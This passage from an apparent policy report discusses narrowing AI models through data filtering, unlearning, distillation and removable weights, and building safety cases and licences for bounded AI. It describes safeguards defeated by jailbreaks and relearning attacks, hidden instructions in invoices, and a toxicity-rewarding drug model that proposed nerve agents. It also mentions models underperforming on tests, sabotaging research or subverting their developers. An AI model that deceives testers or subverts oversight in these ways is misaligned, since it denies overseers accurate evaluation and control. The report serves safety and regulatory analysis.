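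The clause would probably not affect the invoice agent, because its environment is limited to three named servers. An assistant that browses the web for its users is a harder case, because its owner has authorised it to visit almost any site and the brief does not specify how much access is too much. The regulator would decide that, so a company could not tell from the clause alone whether it could legally sell the assistant.

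## Turning a general model into a narrow one

Narrowing a model means changing or replacing it so that it can do only a chosen range of tasks. For example, a regulator would worry less about a web-browsing assistant if its model did not know how to attack the sites it visits. Unlike a network filter, this limit remains when someone copies the model's weights to another computer. Developers can narrow a model in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily someone else can undo them.

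### Refusal training and topic filters

The most common methods do not really narrow the model. In refusal training, a company shows a finished model many forbidden requests paired with polite refusals until the model declines similar requests. A topic filter is a separate program that reads each request or answer and blocks the ones on a forbidden subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says these protections guard against dangerous outputs but leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Dual-use knowledge can help or harm. Virology, for instance, is useful to people who make vaccines and to people who want to design a pathogen.

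Safeguards that hide an ability without removing it fail when a user finds a working jailbreak, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. These safeguards reduce general ability only a little at first, but Anthropic concedes that making them robust is difficult without also degrading the model's answers to harmless requests. They can support a claim about how a system behaves, but they are poor evidence that it lacks an ability.

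### Training from scratch on one domain

A developer can instead build a model that never learns anything outside its domain. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures determined by experiment. The program takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, looks up related sequences from other organisms, and outputs the position of each atom with a confidence estimate. In a 2020 competition its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

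AlphaFold can output only coordinates and confidence scores. This prevents it from doing other tasks, but it also means that nobody needs to check whether it will write a phishing email, and its developers could declare its tasks, inputs and outputs in a few lines.

This method needs a well-defined question, many solved examples and a way to score the answers. Biologists had been collecting protein structures in a public database since 1971. Few other valuable jobs have a comparable database. Jobs that involve reading and writing also need a model that understands language, which developers normally get by training on text about everything.

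### Filtering the training data

A developer who needs a language model can still remove chosen subjects from the text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. The milder one used a small AI classifier to review some of the flagged documents and return the harmless ones. The screening used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

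The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests outside biology.

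The team then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over 10,000 steps, but the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably run it for longer. The team thinks good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP tests and data cost more than $200,000 to produce.

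Filtered models can also use dangerous information they never learned if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer them unaided, but answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. If an agent has a search tool, much of the benefit of filtering therefore depends on what it can find. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented models from using the supplied abstracts. But it quickly stopped working when the team retrained a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

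Two other studies help show how much the result depends on the filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in the Anthropic project *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, chose a filter that caused no significant loss on any test of harmless abilities. Accuracy on questions about weapons fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. More aggressive filters mainly hurt the model's performance in chemistry and biology.

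*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain a dangerous sentence. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and about the same on other subjects.

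Encouragingly, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in these experiments. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt. The models in all these studies are far smaller than frontier models.

Commercial developers already filter training data to some extent. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's statement that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge before training a model whose weights it published. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough it is. Kyle O'Brien, who led the study, has since written that he worries companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He argues that it may work for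 a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a new training run, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. Unlearning tries to remove a subject from an existing model. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), briefly retrains the model on two collections of text, one dangerous and one harmless. This training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on the dangerous text, while keeping it close to its original state on the harmless text.

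After unlearning, the model does badly on the forbidden subject but appears to keep most of the knowledge. According to a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. The survey rates current unlearning as about as robust as refusal training, since both mainly hide knowledge. Newer techniques help somewhat. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), an added step reduced how much models recovered, even when compared with models that had forgotten equally well before retraining.

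### Distilling a new model from an old one

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to investigate why unlearning fails. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. When they retrained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still held knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its behaviour.

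A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle in the same way. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. A student that starts from nothing seems to pick up only what the teacher displays, so a developer can make a teacher unlearn a subject and then distil it into a fresh student. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

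new weights = (1 − α)·(unlearned weights) + α·β·(random noise)

With α at 0, the weights do not change, and with α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch. With values in between, repair takes less computing power but protection is weaker. At its strongest setting, the method withstood retraining as well as a model trained from the start on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computing power. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training text.

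The student also inherits any damage to abilities the teacher was meant to keep. In a test that removed multiplication and division but tried to keep addition and subtraction, a teacher treated with the unlearning method RMU answered only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly. A teacher treated with another method got 80% right.

Companies often use distillation to make a small, cheap model for one job. The furniture manufacturer could run a few thousand old invoices through its rented model, correct the mistakes, and train a small model on the results to produce the same eight fields. A small model trained from random weights should be able to do little except read invoices, though it may need many more examples. Most companies would start from a small general model to save effort, and that model would keep the abilities it already had. Lee and colleagues' student models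 were all as large as their teachers, so the figures do not show how much general ability a smaller student would lose.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Some researchers train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a known part of the network, then delete that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. They let only the reserved weights learn from biology articles. For certain other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

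They then retrained this model and three others on biology until each had recovered the level of a model that had never lost it.

| Method | Retraining steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
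| Removable weights | 350 | 92 million |

Removable weights did as well as the strictest filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but training needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In another test, the training data included 144 million tokens of Spanish that nobody had labelled for removal. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on one million tokens. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to update them too. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, the model could still use information supplied in the prompt.

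*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the developer can switch the modules on or off in 16 combinations after a single training run. The developer could then give a vetted virology laboratory a version that the public does not get.

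The team scored each version by its compute ratio, which is the fraction of a normal model's training needed to predict text equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and 0 means complete removal. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 is a ratio of about 0.00014. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On stories about deadlines, which GRAM was meant to forget, it scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. A model that has never read a story about a deadline can predict one fairly well, because such stories share most of their language with other stories. Removal works best when a model can learn little about a subject from related ones.

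The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, without degrading general performance. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues let their attacker retrain on only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any of its commercial models. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

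### Does skill in one domain need general ability?

The Convergence researchers' case for bounded AI depends on a conjecture about this question. They picture every ability as one dimension of a space, so that each system occupies a point. Let c be that point, B(c) the benefit the system can deliver and D(c) the worst damage it could do. The conjecture is that people can build systems with

B(c) ≥ b and D(c) < d

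where b is a large part of the benefit people hope to get from superintelligence and d is the threshold of catastrophe. They call the region where both conditions hold the Goldilocks zone. Systems in it would have "spiked" profiles, very strong in some abilities and weak in others, and each would be useful in only a few domains.

AlphaFold shows that the zone is not empty when the benefit b is modest. Whether it extends to larger benefits is unknown. The researchers argued in early 2025 that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. They cited a model that answered PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses properly, and people with dyslexia or dyscalculia, who have difficulty in one area but intact general intelligence. They did not know whether this unevenness would last in AI. It now looks less dependable, since GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games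 without instructions. Developers who want a system with uneven abilities will probably have to create the unevenness on purpose.

Some evidence suggests that breadth improves skill. In late 2023, a Microsoft team reported that GPT-4, with careful prompting but no special medical training, answered 90.2% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. But Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with extra training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model that knows only medicine would perform. Such a model would probably do poorly with patients, who describe their symptoms in everyday language and ask about their jobs and families.

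The filtering studies tested whether, conversely, a general model needs every domain, and apparently it does not. Researchers removed weapons-related biology, medicine or virology with little loss of ability in other subjects, and the losses that did occur were in neighbouring ones. Together, these results suggest that a narrow skill often needs a broad foundation, but that the foundation can omit a few chosen subjects. Removing those subjects still leaves a general model.

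### Drug discovery and software engineering

The Convergence researchers say their conjecture is weakest in high-risk domains, where useful and dangerous abilities are entangled. They expect people to judge such domains badly, because the promise of large benefits encourages unjustified optimism and because developers prepare for small, immediate problems instead of rare disasters.

The abilities needed for drug discovery can be partly separated from dangerous ones. A model for drug research does not need to write software or know about politics and society, which would help it manipulate people. Removing those abilities makes it much less likely that the model could escape human control, but someone could still use it to find poisons.

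A narrow model can still be dangerous. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that proposed new drug molecules and penalised any that it predicted would be toxic. In 2022 they reported that, for a conference on chemical weapons, they had made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more poisonous. Nobody made any of them, and making them would be a separate obstacle. But the program was already about as narrow as a regulator could ask for, and a model has to be able to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them. Safeguards for such a tool have to cover who may use it and what the laboratory may synthesise.

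Software engineering is harder still. A programmer who can find and fix a security flaw can usually work out how to exploit it. Programming is also a general ability, because a model that can write any program can build itself new tools, as Astra did in the maze game, or help train another AI. Roland and colleagues removed a small model's knowledge of cybersecurity research papers without hurting its general performance, but a capable programmer might reconstruct much of their content from an understanding of how computers work.

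O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up anywhere. Hacking skill probably falls between the two. A question on LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the further problem that models that keep learning after release could work out the missing knowledge for themselves.

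A company could keep some of the benefit by dividing the work. One narrow model might translate old code from one language to another, and a proof checker or a set of tests might check that the new program does the same as the old. That would cover a useful part of a programmer's job, but not understanding what a customer wants and designing something new.

### What narrowing adds to a demonstration of bounds

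Narrowing a model can cover two gaps that outside limits leave. It still applies after the weights are stolen or published, at least until someone retrains the model, and it reduces the harm users can do with a chatbot's answers. It also makes outside limits easier to trust, since a sandbox doesn't need to be as strong if the model inside is bad at hacking.

O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that an ability is absent and not merely hidden. A developer could therefore declare an excluded ability, an attacker's budget and a maximum score, for example "no better than chance on this test after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million relevant tokens", and an inspector could check the claim by repeating the attack. The result would show only the minimum that a more skilled or better-funded attacker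 could recover. The inspector would also have to run a separate test with the dangerous information in the prompt.

Most of these methods let a developer show only that specific capabilities have been removed, so the model may still have others that nobody thought to remove. To show that a model can do only the tasks on a permitted list, a developer needs a model like AlphaFold, or a model distilled for a single purpose whose output has a fixed form.

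The furniture manufacturer could meet that standard. Its small invoice reader would output only eight fields, and ordinary software would match them to the order and choose a reason code. The system could no longer write the clerks a persuasive note about a supplier's new bank account. A hidden instruction in an invoice might still make the reader misread an amount. The limit on total drafts against an order would catch the error if the amount were too high. The company would have to retrain the reader when suppliers changed their invoices, and it would need people or another system to answer suppliers' emails.

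## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

Tests, proofs, outside enforcement and narrowing each support only some of the invoice agent's limits. To show that the whole system will stay within its declaration, the furniture manufacturer has to combine them and explain why the combination is enough. Engineers in other industries do this in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and people responsible for cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings now use them too.

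### Objective, argument, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the outcome the developer claims to have achieved, such as a risk below a stated level. The evidence includes test results, proofs and inspections. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough, and the scope is the set of conditions in which the argument holds.

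The objective has to be an outcome because a developer can follow every recommended procedure and still build something dangerous. A regulator could not work out how likely a wrong payment is from a statement about process, such as "we used the best available tests", or about a component, such as "the agent has a network filter".

Scope matters more for AI than for most machines, since a better scaffold can make the same model more capable a month later. The paper's sample case, for a system open to the public, allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts. Once the system improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The allowance is a forecast, and Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day suggest that such a forecast could be very wrong.

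### Inability first, then control and trust

*Safety Cases* expects developers to start with inability arguments and to need arguments based on control, trustworthiness and finally deference to AI advisers as systems grow more capable. An inability argument makes the strongest claim about the model itself, which is that it could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

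To support that claim, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) lists the strategies a user or the AI could use to cause the harm if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer than the real strategies and chosen so that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the strategies. The developer trains the model on examples of success at these tasks and shows that it still fails them.

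The training must also be good enough to bring out the ability if the model has it, the system must not gain the ability while it is in use, and the red team must be about as inventive as real attackers. *Safety Cases* argues that the last of these is hard to justify because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task.

Suppose the manufacturer wanted to show that its agent cannot talk a clerk into paying the wrong account. As a proxy task, it could train the agent on notes that had worked before, then have it write 200-character notes to volunteers playing clerks. A frontier model would probably persuade some volunteers, so the manufacturer would need a different argument.

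In a control argument, the developer assumes that some models and users will try their best to cause harm, and shows that the restrictions around the system would stop them. Most of the invoice agent's limits need this kind of argument because software outside the model enforces them.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it reliably won't. The developer needs evidence that the system behaves well in many situations and a reason to expect this to continue. Users may search harder for jailbreaks than the testers did, and a rare input may trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing. *Safety Cases* says that ruling out the possibility that a system is just waiting for a chance to misbehave will probably require fundamental research advances. Deference arguments have the same problem, because the developer must first show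 that the AI advisers are trustworthy.

### One limit of the invoice agent, claim by claim

One limit is that the invoice agent cannot send money to an unapproved account. The agent only drafts payments, so the limit would hold trivially unless "send" includes payments a clerk makes because of something the agent did. An account is approved if the supplier has confirmed it. The objective is that the agent will not cause a payment to an unapproved account over the next 12 months. The scope covers the current model, the five tools and the three clerks.

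The table sets out the argument as a tree. Claims 1 to 4 together support the objective, and each lettered claim supports the numbered claim above it.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The agent cannot pay anyone itself** | 1a and 1b | |
| 1a. It has no login for the bank | Search of every file and key that the agent can read | Inspection of outside limits |
| 1b. It cannot reach the bank's website | Attempts to connect from inside the sandbox, repeated after every change | Testing of outside limits |
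| **2. Every draft it writes names an account on file** | 2a, 2b and 2c | |
| 2a. The software refuses a draft to any other account | Machine-checked proof about the checking program | Formal proof |
| 2b. The agent has no other way to write a draft | Review of permissions on the accounting server, and attacks by a red team | Inspection and testing of outside limits |
| 2c. The agent cannot change the accounts on file | The same review and attacks | Inspection and testing of outside limits |
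| **3. Suppliers have confirmed the accounts on file** | Records of a phone call to the supplier before each change | Audit of people's work |
| **4. The agent will not lead a clerk to pay another account** | Review of past notes, and trials in which clerks receive misleading ones | Testing of behaviour |

Claim 4 is the weakest because it depends on what a language model writes and how tired people respond to it, while the others depend on software that someone can inspect or a procedure that the company can audit. Even after a year without a bad note, the 3/n rule allows for about three in the next year. Claim 3 is the next weakest because a fraudster can phone a clerk too, though the company would face that risk without AI.

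The company can also use the tree to decide where to spend its money. More tests of the notes would help a little. Removing the free-text note and leaving only the reason codes would help much more, as would having the bank reject any payee that is not on an approved list. The bank's list would make claim 4 a claim about a limit enforced outside the AI system, but a manager would have to add each new supplier to the list.

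The four claims support the objective only if they cover every route by which the agent could cause a wrong payment. The company reasons that the agent must either pay directly, draft a payment that a clerk releases, or persuade a clerk to enter one by hand. A good red team would look for a route the company may have missed. For instance, if the program that displays the clerks' queue had a security flaw, a note could carry code that runs on a clerk's computer, which can reach the bank.

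### When the regulator accepts trust

A developer can also write a safety case for a system that has no list of permitted tasks. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage the results. The developers would train the agent by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, hoping that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one.

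The sketch depends on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest, the agent will not become much less honest in use, and the setting it is used in tolerates some errors. None of these claims restricts which research questions the agent may take on. The sketch also lists research problems that would have to be solved before the argument could be compelling.

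Under a rule that requires declared bounds, a developer's safety case must show that the system stays within those bounds. A trustworthiness argument is poorly suited to this because it starts from the premise that the system could exceed them.

Under ControlAI's definition, the two kinds of case are nearly the same, because a successful trustworthiness argument about the capabilities of concern would be enough for an AI to count as bounded. The regulator's list of capabilities would replace the developer's declaration of tasks, inputs, resources and environment.

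If a regulator accepted such an argument, a company could legally sell a general assistant without declaring what it is for. The company's evidence would come from training records and behavioural tests, and the tests could mislead if the model recognised them or underperformed on purpose. Approval could also lapse suddenly if researchers found a new jailbreak or a sign of deception. The rule would then license the models that experts currently trust, and its strictness would depend on how easily those experts were persuaded.

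A legislator could instead specify which arguments are acceptable for each limit. In the invoice case, the rule might accept evidence of good behaviour for limits on the tone of the agent's notes, but require outside enforcement for limits on actions that move money.

### How sure the developer has to be

ControlAI asks for "robust" arguments, which a court or regulator could interpret in several ways, including as a requirement to meet a numerical target. The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats a system as unacceptable if it has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. *Safety Cases* gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a system's period of use, and recommends lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

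The choice of threshold greatly affects the total risk. Suppose that companies released 40 systems a year, that each only just met the 0.1% threshold, and that their failures were independent. The chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. If each system instead had a one in ten million chance, the total would be about one in 250,000, but testing alone could not show that a system met this stricter threshold.

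British safety law instead requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Even if the agent already met a numerical target, the manufacturer would have to drop the free-text note, because doing so costs almost nothing. But an employer can meet this standard while considerable risk remains, if every further precaution is too expensive. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, therefore also sets an upper limit. It normally treats an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable.

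Legislators could also borrow the criminal courts' standard and require a case that leaves no reasonable doubt. Of the three standards, this one is closest to "cannot exceed". The manufacturer could probably meet it for claims 1a and 2a, but not for claim 4. A regulator who applied it to claims about a frontier model's intentions could refuse every one, since experts still disagree about how such models work.

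Under each of these standards the developer would carry the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* assumes that a system is unsafe until its developer provides a convincing argument that it is safe. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an accused employer must similarly prove in court that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes an AI developer responsible for providing assurance that the system's performance is acceptable. By December 2026 OpenAI's leaders had proposed a similar rule for their own industry, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. They want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but they do not specify who would enforce this.

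The developer writes the safety case that the regulator reads, and it has a strong incentive to leave out possibilities that weaken it. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" describing how the system could fail, and that the regulator judge the two together.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Developers can put a probability on each claim in the tree. Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer judges that claims 1 and 2 each have a 0.1% chance of being false during the year, claim 3 a 1% chance and claim 4 a 3% chance. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most their sum, 4.2%, however the failures are related. Halving the doubt about claim 4 would lower this sum by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for halving the doubt about both claims 1 and 2.

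This sum leaves out the chance that the tree itself is wrong, for example because it omits the route through the clerks' display. Let r be the risk if the argument is sound, u the chance that it is unsound, and h the risk if it is unsound. Then

total risk ≤ r + u·h

If the developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but reviewers see a 1% chance that the argument is unsound and an unsound argument would mean a 10% risk, the total risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the developer's figure. Toby Ord and two colleagues made this point in 2010 about calculations that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. To meet the target of one in ten million, with the same 10% risk if the argument is unsound, reviewers would need to see less than a one in a million chance that it is unsound, and nobody could honestly claim that about a new technology.

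A very small risk estimate in a safety case is mostly a claim about the quality of the reasoning. Some engineers therefore write each doubt into the case as a "defeater", a stated reason why a step might be wrong, which the developer has to answer.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as a paper exercise to confirm this. Of the hazards BAE listed, it left more than 40% open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that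 a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. An AI company whose agent had gone a year without making a wrong payment might easily assume, in the same way, that the agent was safe.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that safety cases for frontier AI risk becoming this kind of "paper safety". They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Engineers develop a safety case from the first design decisions until the machine is retired, while frontier AI researchers mostly write theirs after development, to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and passing the final tests is only one part of the case.

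They also find gaps in published examples. One example cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but it does not show that a written opposing view would be useless to a regulator.

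The criticism applies more to frontier models than to the invoice agent, whose safety comes largely from an early decision to give it five tools and no bank login. An AI company could make similar decisions, such as filtering its training data, and include them in its safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing cannot establish the one-in-a-billion failure rates that safety-critical industries often need, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how a system works inside. They consider such understanding infeasible for AI at present, because a model's behaviour comes from training and developers cannot explain it in detail. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

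They propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers do understand. They describe a spectrum of safety cases, and those at one end don't rely on the AI's good behaviour at all. Claims 1 and 2 in the invoice tree are at that end, while claim 4 relies on the model to some extent. They also warn that many accidents happen because engineers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Leaving the clerks out of the tree would be a mistake of this kind.

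Simple guards are not always available. A self-driving car's guard has to detect other vehicles, which itself takes AI, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some systems will need both approaches. A chatbot has the same problem, because only another model or a person can judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

### An attempt at the highest assurance level

The most detailed attempt to meet aviation's standards with a neural network is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study by engineers at GE. It describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown. The study assumes the highest design assurance level, A, which applies when a failure could be catastrophic.

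Three cameras each feed a separate network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. The flight computer compares the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The network is tiny by modern standards, with about 160 neurons in four layers. It learned from about 179,000 images of one simulated aircraft on one simulated runway, and its error was four to six times as large on night images as on images taken in other light.

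The engineers' argument makes three main claims, which are that the requirements describe what people want, that the system meets them in foreseeable conditions, and that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect. The third claim, which they call innocuity, is close to boundedness, and they found it the most complicated. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each part of the code to a requirement and remove the rest, but they can't do this with the parts of a neural network.

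They therefore replaced it with a demand that the developer identify every way the network could contribute to an accident and counter each one, either inside the component or after it. They concede that it is hard to prove such a list is complete. They also expect operating conditions to be "unbounded" in practice, so the network may always meet an ordinary image that it gets wrong. Their main safeguard is a rule that the flight computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But if the three networks were trained on the same images, they might all make the same mistake at night, and their agreement would not trigger the rule. The engineers present the three-unit design as a simple illustration.

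The study states the premises but does not supply the evidence for them. Its open questions include how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to check that a dataset represents real conditions. The study is also not FAA policy. The FAA's roadmap notes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses of AI. A company making the same kind of case for a frontier model would face a far larger network, no short list of measured outputs, and users who actively try to make it fail. The study's rule about training data does not cover variations designed to deceive the network.

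### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, with training of its most capable models paused, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

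According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), OpenAI requires a colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety case to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, which resembles an internal risk case. Senior research and safety leaders then review both documents, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, much as a reactor must shut down when its operators cannot restore required equipment. If someone finds a flaw that may invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every related run.

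OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026). For now, OpenAI's own managers decide whether a vulnerability is serious enough to stop a run.

OpenAI's safety argument changes as a model moves towards customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and cuts training off from the internet. This is a control argument, much of which red teams can check. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI gives more weight to alignment, alongside controls on the system. The safety argument for the public product, which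 reaches the most people, therefore depends more on trusting the model's alignment than the argument for the training run does.

OpenAI has hired outside assessors to examine part of that trust. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo Research will test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are the right claims for arguing that a model can be trusted not to subvert its developers, but a model could satisfy all four and still do whatever a customer asked in an undeclared field.

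## Licensing, inspection and changes after approval

A safety case describes a system as it was when the developer wrote the case. To enforce a ban on unbounded AI, a regulator would have to decide who needs permission, check the evidence, and notice when a system has changed so much that the evidence no longer applies. ControlAI's two briefs propose a national regulator that would do this by issuing three types of licence, for training models, running large data centres and building applications.

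### What each licence would check

Under ControlAI's proposal, an AI company would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, a threshold the EU also uses. The applicant would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that becomes too dangerous. The regulator could examine the training data, the sandbox and the shutdown procedures before the model exists, but would have to test the model's abilities during and after training.

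Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if their capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A site at the threshold would take just over three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and one ten times larger would take 116 days. The records would help inspectors find unlicensed training runs but not determine what a trained model can do.

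The furniture manufacturer would need an application licence, because it builds on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic for applications with "no significant capability upgrades". The manufacturer could therefore probably get its licence without anyone reading its declaration, even though companies like it are in the best position to write a useful one.

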